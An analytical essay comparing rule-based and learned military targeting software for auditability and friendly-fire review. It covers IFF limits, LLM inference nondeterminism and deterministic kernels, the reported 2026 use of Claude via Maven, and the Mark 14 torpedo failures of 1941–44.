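# Deterministic and Learned Targeting Software: Auditability, Friendly Fire and Post-Incident Review

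## Background: targeting software, friendly fire and the argument for fixed rules

Targeting software turns sensor data into a decision or proposal about what to attack. Armed forces have relied on it for about half a century, mostly in air defence, where missiles and aircraft can arrive faster than a crew can respond by hand. For most of that time, people wrote the rules the software followed. In 2017 the United States began to add machine learning, in which a program learns its decision rule from examples. In 2026 American forces used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to help choose targets in Iran.

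Any of this software can contribute to friendly fire (also called fratricide), which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Some analysts argue that if people wrote the software's rules, engineers can later trace the decision to the rule that caused it and change that rule, whereas software that learned from data may have no such rule to find. This argument leads easily to the view that armed forces should prefer written rules in weapons, even if the software performs somewhat worse.

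### From sensor to shot

The HAWK, an American surface-to-air missile system of the Cold War, needed little information to fire on aircraft automatically. Frank Kendall, who later became US Air Force secretary, operated a HAWK unit in Europe in 1973. He could have set a switch on his console to "automatic" and watched the system shoot down aircraft. By his account, the data it needed were the aircraft's heading, speed and altitude, and whether it was sending an IFF signal. Sydney Freedberg reports Kendall's story in Breaking Defense's *Ethical Terminators, or how DoD learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2023).

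An engagement takes five steps from radar signal to missile launch: detection, tracking, classification, identification and the decision to fire. Military writers call such a sequence a kill chain, a term that *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, applies to the series of tactical processes and decisions involving weapons use. In detection, the radar sends out pulses and a processor compares each returning echo with a threshold, treating stronger echoes as objects and weaker ones as noise. The software then links successive detections into a track and works out heading, speed and altitude from how the position changes. If it links echoes from two different aircraft, the error carries through to every later step. Classification determines what sort of object the track is (a fighter, a helicopter, a missile), and identification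 determines whose it is.

Identification is the step that should prevent friendly fire, and one of its main tools is identification friend or foe (IFF). A transmitter alongside the radar sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a civilian aircraft without the military codes also gives no valid answer, nor does a friendly one whose transponder has failed or holds yesterday's code. IFF therefore cannot confirm an enemy, and any rule that treats silence as hostile will sometimes select a friendly aircraft as a target.

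Kendall gave the inputs but no thresholds, so this example uses an invented rule that marks a track hostile if it is inbound, faster than 250 metres per second, below 10,000 metres and returns no valid IFF reply. With the switch on automatic, the system then launches, while with the switch off it shows a symbol on a screen and the lieutenant decides whether to fire. In both modes, software in present-day systems carries out most of the steps before that point. The person deciding whether to fire therefore sees a track that software has already assembled and labelled, and if he simply accepts the label, nobody has considered that the transponder might be broken.

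An air-defence engagement is only one part of targeting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the whole cycle into four phases: setting objectives, finding targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, operate only in the mission phase. Decision-support software, which filters information, makes forecasts or recommends actions, is used in several phases and can put a building on a target list long before anyone fires at it. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill immediately, while one by decision-support software does harm only if a person acts on it.

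### In, on and out of the loop

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, published a paper on autonomous weapons, addressed to Congress. The paper classifies human involvement using a scale from the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. With a human in the loop, the system stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can observe and correct the system in time. The official American term "autonomous weapon system" means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which includes both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems.

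These labels differ mostly in how much time passes between the system's mistake and a person's correction. The same automatic setting on Kendall's HAWK put a human on the loop if he could have stopped a wrong launch, and out of the loop if he could not.

ARI argues that people need at least roughly three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and that extra time keeps helping up to about seven seconds. It therefore asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The evidence for so exact a figure is thin. ARI cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian comparison of combat-identification aids, but taking back control of a car is a different task from operating air defences. ARI would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, which seem to include much of air defence.

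The degree of human control and the kind of software are separate questions, although public debate often confuses them. As Breaking Defense points out, Patriot and Aegis, the main air-defence systems of the US Army and Navy, have had fully automatic modes for decades, with no machine learning in them. Blanchard and Bruun note that some definitions of an autonomous weapon even include landmines. A language model, by contrast, can be subject to several layers of human approval. The argument for fixed rules is about the software, whatever the degree of human control.

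### Written rules, learned weights and reasoning

Software is rule-based when its decisions follow conditions that people wrote. The HAWK's automatic mode, as Kendall describes it, is a small example, and Patriot and Aegis are large ones. Freedberg calls Patriot and Aegis "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes". Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes both as incorporating expert systems, the 1980s form of AI in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Suppose a HAWK following the invented rule shoots down a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. An engineer with the recorded track can check the four conditions in order, see that each was met, and find that the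 IFF condition allowed the aircraft to be mistaken for an enemy.

A learned model gets its decision rule from training on data and stores it as numerical weights. One fielded example is the image recognition in Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects of interest in drone footage. In this kind of training, developers give the program many example images, and a procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the program's answers mostly match the known ones. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like from above, and an engineer can inspect every weight without finding one that represents a truck.

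Such a model can fail without containing a bug. ARI reports that Maven's early training images came from the American war in Afghanistan. When the US military applied the software to refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion, it was of little use. In ARI's view, the algorithm worked as designed, but on inputs it was not designed for. The developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

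A reasoning system is a learned model, usually a large language model, that works through intermediate steps before it decides or acts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used one such system, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir.

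"Generate and prioritise" could describe a large or a small role for the software. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes Maven as a platform with many tools that fuse intelligence, track objects, draft and rank courses of action, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. It rejects the idea of an algorithm that turns raw data into an approved target, but finds the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Witnesses before Congress in September argued, however, that human approval may not amount to control once AI has compressed the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,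 critics warn*).

By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story published in Prensa Libre. Anthropic had wanted contract terms against use in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The number of Maven users has doubled since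 January, to more than 100,000, by the official count in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

That turnover can make a past decision harder to review. Kane and Chaudhry contrast the narrow AI of earlier years, which did one task and stayed fixed, with generative models that change constantly. To replay a targeting recommendation from March 2026 by running the system again on the recorded inputs, an inquiry would need a model that the Pentagon no longer uses.

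### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the case for fixed rules runs like this:

1. Engineers can reproduce a rule-based decision and trace it to a rule.
2. They can change the faulty rule without disturbing the rest.
3. Learned models and reasoning systems lack one or both of these properties.
4. Armed forces need both, because of friendly fire, accountability and the law.
5. That need outweighs whatever learned systems add in performance.

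If all five hold, armed forces should prefer rule-based software in weapons. ARI makes nearly all of this argument.

Premise 1 restates ARI almost word for word. ARI writes that in systems such as Aegis and Patriot "a given input produces a given output, and engineers can trace why", though it qualifies this with "in principle". It also writes that these systems' accidents happened within an architecture whose logic was "retrospectively legible". ARI gives little support for the technical description. It takes the line about IF-THEN code from Freedberg, whose article is a journalist's review of the year in policy and offers no engineering documents to support the phrase.

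ARI never states premise 2, but its argument depends on it. If investigators find the bad rule but cannot safely change it, they have explained one accident without preventing the next. The premise is far from obvious, because a repair can introduce a new fault, which engineers call a regression. For example, raising the speed threshold in the invented HAWK rule would spare slow friendly aircraft but also let slow hostile ones through.

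In support of premise 3, ARI describes modern systems as "trained, not programmed". Their decision rules emerge from data, their performance falls off unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and they fail without warning. But ARI is not quite consistent about which property these systems lack. It writes that neural networks are not deterministic algorithms, yet it also warns that an enemy can engineer inputs to fool a learned model wherever the outputs are "a reproducible function of its inputs". The warning presupposes that some learned models do give the same output for the same input. If so, those models lack only the trace to a rule, and premise 3 needs the words "one or both" to cover them.

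The accountability part of Premise 4 has wide support. RUSI insists that commanders and analysts must answer for errors even when no human explicitly decided on the strike. Its example is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians. RUSI tentatively attributes the strike to faulty historical data and a lack of human diligence. Tracing that decision would lead to an outdated record with either kind of software. Kendall agrees about accountability but draws the opposite lesson from it. He told the audience that heard the HAWK story that laws bind people, not machines, so the task is to find a way to hold people responsible for what AI does without limiting what armed forces can do with it. Someone with his view can accept that people must answer for mistakes but deny that this requires a traceable rule.

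ARI itself does not support the remaining premise, premise 5. It grants that learned systems process far more data than people can, speed up decisions and keep working when an enemy jams communications. It proposes the five-second window and a certification that AI systems would have to pass before the Pentagon signs a contract. The Pentagon could adopt both and still buy learned systems in large numbers.

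The premise also assumes that fixed rules and learned models are both available. It is easy to write a rule that uses four numbers from a radar, but hard to write one that recognises a vehicle half hidden by terrain. Breaking Defense gives such a vehicle as an example of the targets that machine learning is making it possible for automated systems to identify. For these targets, the alternative to a learned model may be a human analyst or no identification at all. Air defence is the clearest case in which either kind of software could do the job, so it is the fairest place to compare them.

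## Deterministic, predictable, traceable and explainable: four different properties

ARI describes Aegis and Patriot as having repeatable outputs with traceable causes. Debates about weapons software often assume that operators could also have predicted such outputs and that somebody can explain them. Software can have one of these properties and lack another, so it matters which ones the argument for fixed rules depends on.

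### Four definitions

Software is deterministic if the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output. Internal state is whatever the software holds in memory when an input arrives, such as a track's history, the clock time, or the seed from which a random-number generator computes its sequence.

Software is predictable if a person who knows it can say in advance what it will do in a given situation, accurately enough for the purpose. Predictability depends on the person and the situation as well as the code.

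It is traceable if an engineer can follow an output back, step by step, to the input and the instruction that produced it.

It is explainable if someone can give the reasons for an output in a form that the person concerned can understand and use.

These terms have no settled definitions. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says that military AI is usually required to do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. But the institute's press release *Mystery Machines* (2020) noted "significant ambiguity" about what "predictable" and "understandable" mean. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, divides understandability into explainability, which concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it did and what the decision means to the user. Here, "explainable" covers both.

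What counts as an explanation depends on who it is for. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four existing definitions and combines them into one: an explanation is information that helps a representative of a target group understand a matter, in a given context and with a given goal. Its running example is a smart coffee machine, whose buyers, repairers and programmers all need different explanations. So do the people who work with an air-defence battery. An engineer investigating a launch wants to know which condition allowed it. The lieutenant at the console has a few seconds and wants to know whether the track might be friendly. A printout of every condition the software checked would answer the engineer's question but be useless to the lieutenant.

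### Where the properties come apart

An image-recognition network with frozen weights, run on one chip one picture at a time, will normally be deterministic. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic that makes up most of a network's computation, 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), and every result matched to the last bit. But determinism doesn't explain an output or make it correct. A network could label the same picture of a bus a missile launcher 1,000 times out of 1,000, and the repetition would not show why. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a computer-science paper that defines determinism for language models, points out that a system can meet the paper's definition and still produce the wrong output.

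An engineer could in principle trace such a network's computation by writing out each multiplication, but the trace would have millions or billions of steps, and nobody could call any one of them right or wrong. The argument for fixed rules depends on a stronger kind of traceability, in which the trace ends at an instruction that a person wrote for a reason and that someone else can judge by itself. From here on, "traceable" has this stronger sense.

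Traceable code can still behave in ways its programmers did not predict. Thirty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a billion combinations (2 to the power of 30), and no test programme covers them all. Timing makes prediction harder still. In an invented example, one sensible rule allows five seconds for a new track to return an IFF reply, and another marks a fast, diving track as hostile if the software holds no valid reply. A friendly jet comes out from behind a mountain already in a dive, the radar starts a new track, and the hostile rule applies two seconds before the reply would have arrived. An engineer with a good recording could find the fault in an afternoon, even though someone reading the rules one at a time might never have predicted it.

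Research on language models provides a real but harmless example of deterministic code having an unexpected effect. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the same model gives different answers on different GPUs. One model's prompt template, an ordinary piece of hand-written code, inserts the current date into every prompt. Test runs that went past midnight therefore gave the model different prompts on different GPUs, which looked exactly like a hardware effect. This made answers diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts where there would otherwise have been no divergence. The template was deterministic, given the date, and once the researchers found the cause, they solved the problem by holding the date constant. The case gives some support to advocates of written rules, because the trace led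 straight to a repair, but it doesn't support the idea that people can foresee what written rules will do.

Predictability seems to come mostly from simplicity and a stable setting. The Dutch peace organisation PAX makes this point about older defensive weapons in *Increasing Complexity* (2023). These weapons have fixed and fairly simple target profiles, such as munitions in the sky, so the operator is more likely to understand what might trigger them. The operator is also on site and knows roughly where the weapon will strike. Neither advantage follows from determinism, and a rule-based system loses both if it becomes complicated enough or is used far enough from its operator.

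Many products also mix the two kinds of software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) follow military decision-support software from the intricate decision trees of the 1970s to models that developers train on data. They describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, in which neural networks pick out vehicles and structures in sensor feeds, and user-defined rules then trigger notifications. An engineer can trace a false alarm in such a product back to the user's rule and its input, "vehicle detected", but no further, because a network supplied that input. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Traceability supports their argument, since it can hold for a product's rules but not for its neural networks.

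### Why a language model can answer the same prompt differently

Language models are known for inconsistent answers, and some of that inconsistency is deliberate. A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step then picks one, usually with some randomness. Setting the "temperature" to 0 removes this randomness by making the sampler always take the highest-scoring token, but the answers still vary.

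Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so if it keeps three, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1.

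According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of the sums changes from one run to the next mainly because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, split up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, so the rounding in one person's answer depends on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that a GPU does many sums in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. The company quotes a version of this from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and disagrees, saying that when a language model computes an answer, the order of the sums almost never depends on which part of the chip finishes first. *DiFR* (2025) describes a further dependence in "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks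 can depend on what other people's requests contain.

Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as the input. Given the same set of requests from all users, it returns the same answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch even though the result of a request depends on which batch it lands in. An individual user controls only one request and may get different answers when repeating it.

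The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which put "have" ahead. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed word can alter everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under ordinary server load. The paired answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most diverged almost completely.

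Reasoning systems are affected most because they write so much before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. For an ordinary model of similar size, the figures were under 2 points and about 200 tokens. With higher-precision arithmetic, the variation on these problems almost disappeared. In military use, a reasoning system that ranks two nearly equal targets could put a different one first when the server is busy.

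### What the fixes achieved

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the kernels within the month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), and its rival vLLM has a similar mode. But Gond and colleagues found that if just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, the whole server's throughput dropped from 931 tokens a second to about 415. They proposed generating text the fast way, recomputing it in short stretches under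 fixed conditions, and discarding whatever doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to keep their shape constant, so most existing kernels can stay as they are.

Two papers from September 2026 report progress on this and show that earlier fixes were incomplete. Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment, the same prompt and initial sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical logits at each position. Random sampling is compatible with this definition, as long as someone records the seed. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each in two configurations. Three of the four configurations passed every test on a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every category of test on a Gemma model. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and has a machine-checked proof, though it runs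 more slowly than the ordinary modes. Cooper and colleagues dealt with differences between types of GPU. For the layers that do most of the arithmetic, their kernels gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips in every case they tried.

ARI's statement that neural networks are not deterministic algorithms is wrong as a general claim. Many deployed language models are nondeterministic because their operators prefer speed, and an armed force that wanted repeatable answers could get them by accepting slower output. It would have good reason to do so, because replaying an incident with one input altered is informative only if any change in the output comes from that alteration and not from the load on the server.

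The Feynman test also shows that nondeterminism can be fairly harmless. Queens is in New York City, so the two versions of that sentence agree, and anyone who knew the model could have predicted their substance. For a commander, a system that varies its wording but reliably identifies the same vehicle is better than one that repeats exactly the same mistake.

### One radar track, two wrong answers

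Developers can therefore make targeting software deterministic. An invented example shows what is harder to achieve. A friendly jet with a broken transponder is descending towards its base. Its radar track shows a speed of 280 metres per second, an altitude of 5,000 metres, a dive angle of 12 degrees and no valid IFF reply.

The first piece of software follows a rule that marks a track as hostile if it is faster than 250 metres per second, is diving at more than 10 degrees and has sent no valid IFF reply. The jet meets all three conditions, so the software marks it as hostile.

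The second is a small classifier that learned four weights from past tracks. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and marks the track as hostile if the total exceeds 3.0.

| Input | Value in the formula | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in hundreds of metres per second | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.52 |
| Altitude, in kilometres | 5.0 | −0.2 | −1.00 |
| Dive angle, in tens of degrees | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
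| No valid IFF reply (1 if none, 0 otherwise) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Total | | | 3.46 |

The total is 3.46, so the classifier also marks the jet as hostile. Both programs are deterministic, and both are wrong.

An engineer can tell from the rule that altitude played no part, that all three conditions had to hold, and that the jet would have been safe at a dive angle of 10 degrees or less. She can then ask why the limit is 10 degrees. If the specification shows that its writers had missiles in mind and never thought of a pilot making a steep descent, she has found a mistake and the person or office that made it.

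She can say a good deal about the classifier too. Speed contributed most to the total. A valid IFF reply would have lowered the total to 2.36, and level flight would have lowered it to 2.62. The total was only 0.46 above the threshold, so this was a fairly close call, which she could not have learned from the rule. But she cannot find the mistake. With a speed weight of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the total would have been 2.90 and the jet would have been safe, but that does not make 0.9 an error. The training procedure set all four weights together, as a compromise over all the examples. Nobody chose the 0.9 or specified what it is for. The examples may have included too few friendly jets in steep descents, but she would have to test that hypothesis.

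Even so, this classifier is easy to explain, probably easier than a rule with 400 conditions. Software becomes opaque because of its size and the way its layers interact, not simply because it learned from data. In a deep network, the inputs may be pixels and the weights number in the millions or more. The effect of any one weight depends on what the rest of the picture contains, so a table like the one above would mean nothing to a human reader. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) notes that the usual remedy, a simpler model that imitates the network, only approximates what the network did.

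### Auditing is not explaining

Software is auditable if an outsider can check from records how its makers built it and what it did. People who want accountability often confuse this with being explainable. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation against standards set in advance, whether or not the system is explainable. This depends on documentation, data with a traceable origin, and access to logs. One of the paper's examples is an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The audit found bias against defendants of colour, a pattern across many people that auditors can establish without explaining any single score.

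A deep network can therefore be quite auditable. If the developer keeps the training images, the test results, each version of the weights and a log of every output, an outsider can establish that the training images didn't include a certain type of aircraft, or that the unit was running a version that had failed its tests. Determinism also helps. *DiFR* observes that with deterministic kernels on fixed hardware, a checker can rerun the model and see whether the output is exactly the same. This would show whether the model on file produced the logged recommendation, but not why it did so.

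Rule-based software can be fully traceable for its manufacturer while nobody else is able to inspect it. Marijan expects armed forces to evaluate their AI systems internally and rarely let outsiders do so, because states fear revealing weaknesses to an enemy. That fear applies just as much to a list of IF-THEN rules, which an enemy could read far more easily than a file of weights. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find internal audits very credible. Buying rule-based weapons does not solve this problem, so an armed force has to decide separately what to record and whom to give access.

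### What premises 1 and 3 should claim

Premise 1 was that engineers can reproduce a rule-based decision and trace it to a rule. Reproducibility does little to distinguish rule-based software, since engineers can also reproduce the decision of a frozen network, and now that of a language model if the operator has invested in making it reproducible. A better version of the premise is that engineers with a record of the inputs, the internal state and the timing can trace a wrong decision by rule-based software to a condition that a person wrote and that others can judge by itself.

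Premise 3 was that learned models and reasoning systems lack reproducibility, traceability or both. It should drop reproducibility and cover only large learned models, including reasoning systems, which are not traceable even when they run deterministically. Limiting it to large models is a concession, because a classifier with four weights is nearly traceable. A learned model small enough to read might suit some air defence tasks that use only a few numbers from a radar.

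The new premise 1 is also narrower than it may seem, because it covers only what engineers can find out afterwards, and only if the system kept the right records. In the case of the jet behind the mountain, a log that left out the two seconds between the hostile label and the IFF reply would show three conditions correctly met and no fault.

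## Diagnosing simple weapons: American torpedo failures, 1941 to 1944

The Mark 14 torpedo, the main weapon of American submarines in the Second World War, went to war in December 1941 with three serious faults. The US Navy took until the autumn of 1943 to find and repair them all, although the torpedo was simple enough to need no software. Its designers built its rules into springs, valves and gears, with a few vacuum tubes for a magnetic sensor. If fixed behaviour makes faults easy to trace, they should be easiest to trace in a weapon this simple.

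### How the Mark 14 kept depth, steered and exploded

The Mark 14 torpedo was about 20 feet long. Its steam turbines drove it at 46 knots for up to 4,500 yards or at 31.5 knots for up to 9,000. Before firing, the crew set its course and running depth. A gyroscope's spinning wheel kept pointing the same way however the torpedo moved, which gave the steering gear a fixed reference. If the torpedo drifted off course, the steering gear turned the rudder to bring it back.

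The torpedo controlled its depth using water pressure, which rises with depth. Water entered a small opening in the torpedo's skin and pressed on a hydrostat, a pressure-sensitive device. If the pressure was too low for the set depth, the mechanism tilted the horizontal rudders to take the torpedo down. If the pressure was too high, it tilted them to bring the torpedo up. A pendulum helped keep these movements steady.

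The Mark 6 exploder could set off the warhead when the torpedo hit a ship or when it passed near a steel hull. As a safety delay, the rush of water first turned a small turbine, whose gears pushed the detonator into place over the first 450 yards. After that, a collision would jolt a heavy ring and release a firing pin, which struck a cap and started the explosion. The magnetic trigger worked because a steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field. Passing near one induced a voltage in a coil, which triggered a circuit that moved the same ring. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office in charge of torpedoes, wanted the magnetic trigger because an explosion under the keel would strike a warship where it had no armour. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, describes the exploder in detail, as does a technical history from the Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners.

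An engineer could have written all this as a few IF-THEN rules. Every Mark 14 worked the same way, apart from small differences in manufacture.

### Ten feet too deep

The misses began in the first month of the war. On 24 December 1941, USS Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four ships, the last four from a textbook position, and hit nothing (Cox, 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*). In the first weeks of the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines, submarines made 45 attacks with at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes and sank three ships (Matthews, 2011, *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, Naval Postgraduate School).

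The Bureau blamed the crews for the failures, and early in 1942 it sent an expert to watch them prepare torpedoes. His report put all the blame on them, but a staff officer whom Matthews quotes recalled that the expert had pointed out no faults in their work and had himself turned a gyroscope backwards, which would have made the torpedo run erratically.

By then the Bureau had some evidence against the torpedo. In October 1941 its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had found that Mark 14s ran about four feet too deep. According to the Naval Submarine League's history, the submarine commands heard of this only in the spring of 1942. Newport attributed the error to having calibrated the torpedoes with practice heads that were lighter than real warheads, but this accounted for only part of it.

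Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, used a fishing net to get a better measurement. On 20 June 1942 his men fired a Mark 14 through a net in Frenchman Bay, after filling its practice head with calcium chloride solution so that it weighed the same as a warhead. They had set the torpedo to run at 10 feet, but it cut the net at 25. Two more shots the next day ran 8 and 11 feet too deep, HistoryNet reports. The average error across the three shots was about 11 feet.

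The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedo properly, but Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. The head of the Navy, Admiral Ernest King, then intervened. After more net firings, the Bureau told the fleet on 1 August 1942 that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet too deep. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes.

The torpedo ran too deep because of its heavy warhead and the position of its pressure opening. The designers had moved the depth gear back towards the tail. Water flowing past a fast torpedo raises the pressure on its skin at the nose and lowers it along much of the tail. At 45 knots, the extra pressure at the tip of the nose equals that of 88 feet of water. If the pressure at an opening in the tail were low by a tenth of that amount, the torpedo would run nearly nine feet too deep.

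Newport should have caught this in testing, but its measuring instrument had the same error. The depth and roll recorder in the practice head also calculated depth from pressure, measured at a point on the torpedo's skin where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount. If a torpedo set for 10 feet ran at 20, the moving water lowered the pressure at the tail opening to the value for 10 feet, so the depth gear kept the torpedo at 20 feet. The recorder also showed 10 feet. Tank checks could not reveal the problem because the recorder read correctly in still water.

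Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets before the war, but when the nets and the recorder gave different depths, it discounted the nets, which rarely hung straight. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found mud on the heads of many of its practice torpedoes, which had hit the bottom 90 feet down. This was even more direct evidence of deep running, but the Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance.

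Fixed behaviour did help at this stage, because crews could correct for a consistent error. HistoryNet relates that Lockwood ordered his captains to adjust their depth settings as soon as he had the net results, well before anyone had explained the error. In January 1942, the Bureau had likewise told crews to expect a four-foot error in an older torpedo, the Mark 10. As *Torpedoes* puts it, "a predictable error posed no problem to submarines". Engineers began moving the Mark 14's pressure opening to the middle of the body only in the second half of 1943, so crews relied on the correction for about a year.

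The correction worked because the error was roughly constant. The part caused by water flow grows with the square of the speed, so it would have been less than half as large at 31.5 knots, but crews seldom used that setting. A learned model with frozen weights also repeats its mistakes when given the same input, but its errors can differ between inputs, in which case subtracting a single number won't correct them.

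### Explosions short of the target

With the depth corrected, more torpedoes reached their targets and a second fault became visible. Some exploded as much as 50 feet short of the ship. On 9 April 1943 USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox writes that seven would have hit, but they exploded early and lightly damaged one carrier.

Part of the explanation was that torpedoes now ran at the right depth. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side enters the ship's magnetic field before it reaches the hull, and the exploder could fire there. Location also mattered, because the Mark 6 responded to change in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. At Newport, where the earth's field points steeply downwards at about 60 degrees, the horizontal change is sharpest almost directly under the keel. Nearer the magnetic equator, where much of the submarine war took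 place, the field lies flatter and the sharpest change is farther from the keel.

Like Project Maven's software in Ukraine, the Mark 6 operated in conditions it was not designed for. Written or mechanical rules do not prevent such failures. An engineer could eventually explain why the Mark 6 failed near the equator, but only after somebody had asked how its trigger would behave there.

The Navy had given its engineers few chances to test the Mark 6 exploder against a real target. Newport did so only twice before the war, both times in 1926. *A New Perspective*, an article in The Submarine Review that partly defends the Bureau, reports that the first torpedo passed under the hulk of an old submarine without exploding and the second sank it. *Torpedoes* credits the sinking to the first shot. A torpedo cost about $10,000, and later trials used practice heads, with an upward-looking camera in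 place of the magnetic sensor. In 1939 Newport reported premature explosions that it could not explain. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the station's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

Secrecy made matters worse. The Bureau feared that enemies would redesign their hulls if they learned of the Mark 6, so for years it did not tell its own fleet that the exploder existed. It instead issued the Mark 5, a lookalike without the magnetic parts. Crews normally set practice torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and these shots would have been ideal trials of the Mark 6 if crews had had it. The Bureau did not begin training selected officers and sending a limited number of exploders to the fleet until the summer of 1941. Germany, Britain and Italy had already developed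 magnetic exploders of their own.

Nobody knew how common premature explosions were. Submariners put them at about 10 percent of shots, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, said no more than 2 percent. For 1,800 torpedoes, those rates would mean about 180 premature explosions or at most 36. Through a periscope, an explosion 50 feet from a ship can look like a hit, so a captain could report it as one. Some of the best evidence came from decoded Japanese radio messages that mentioned the early explosions.

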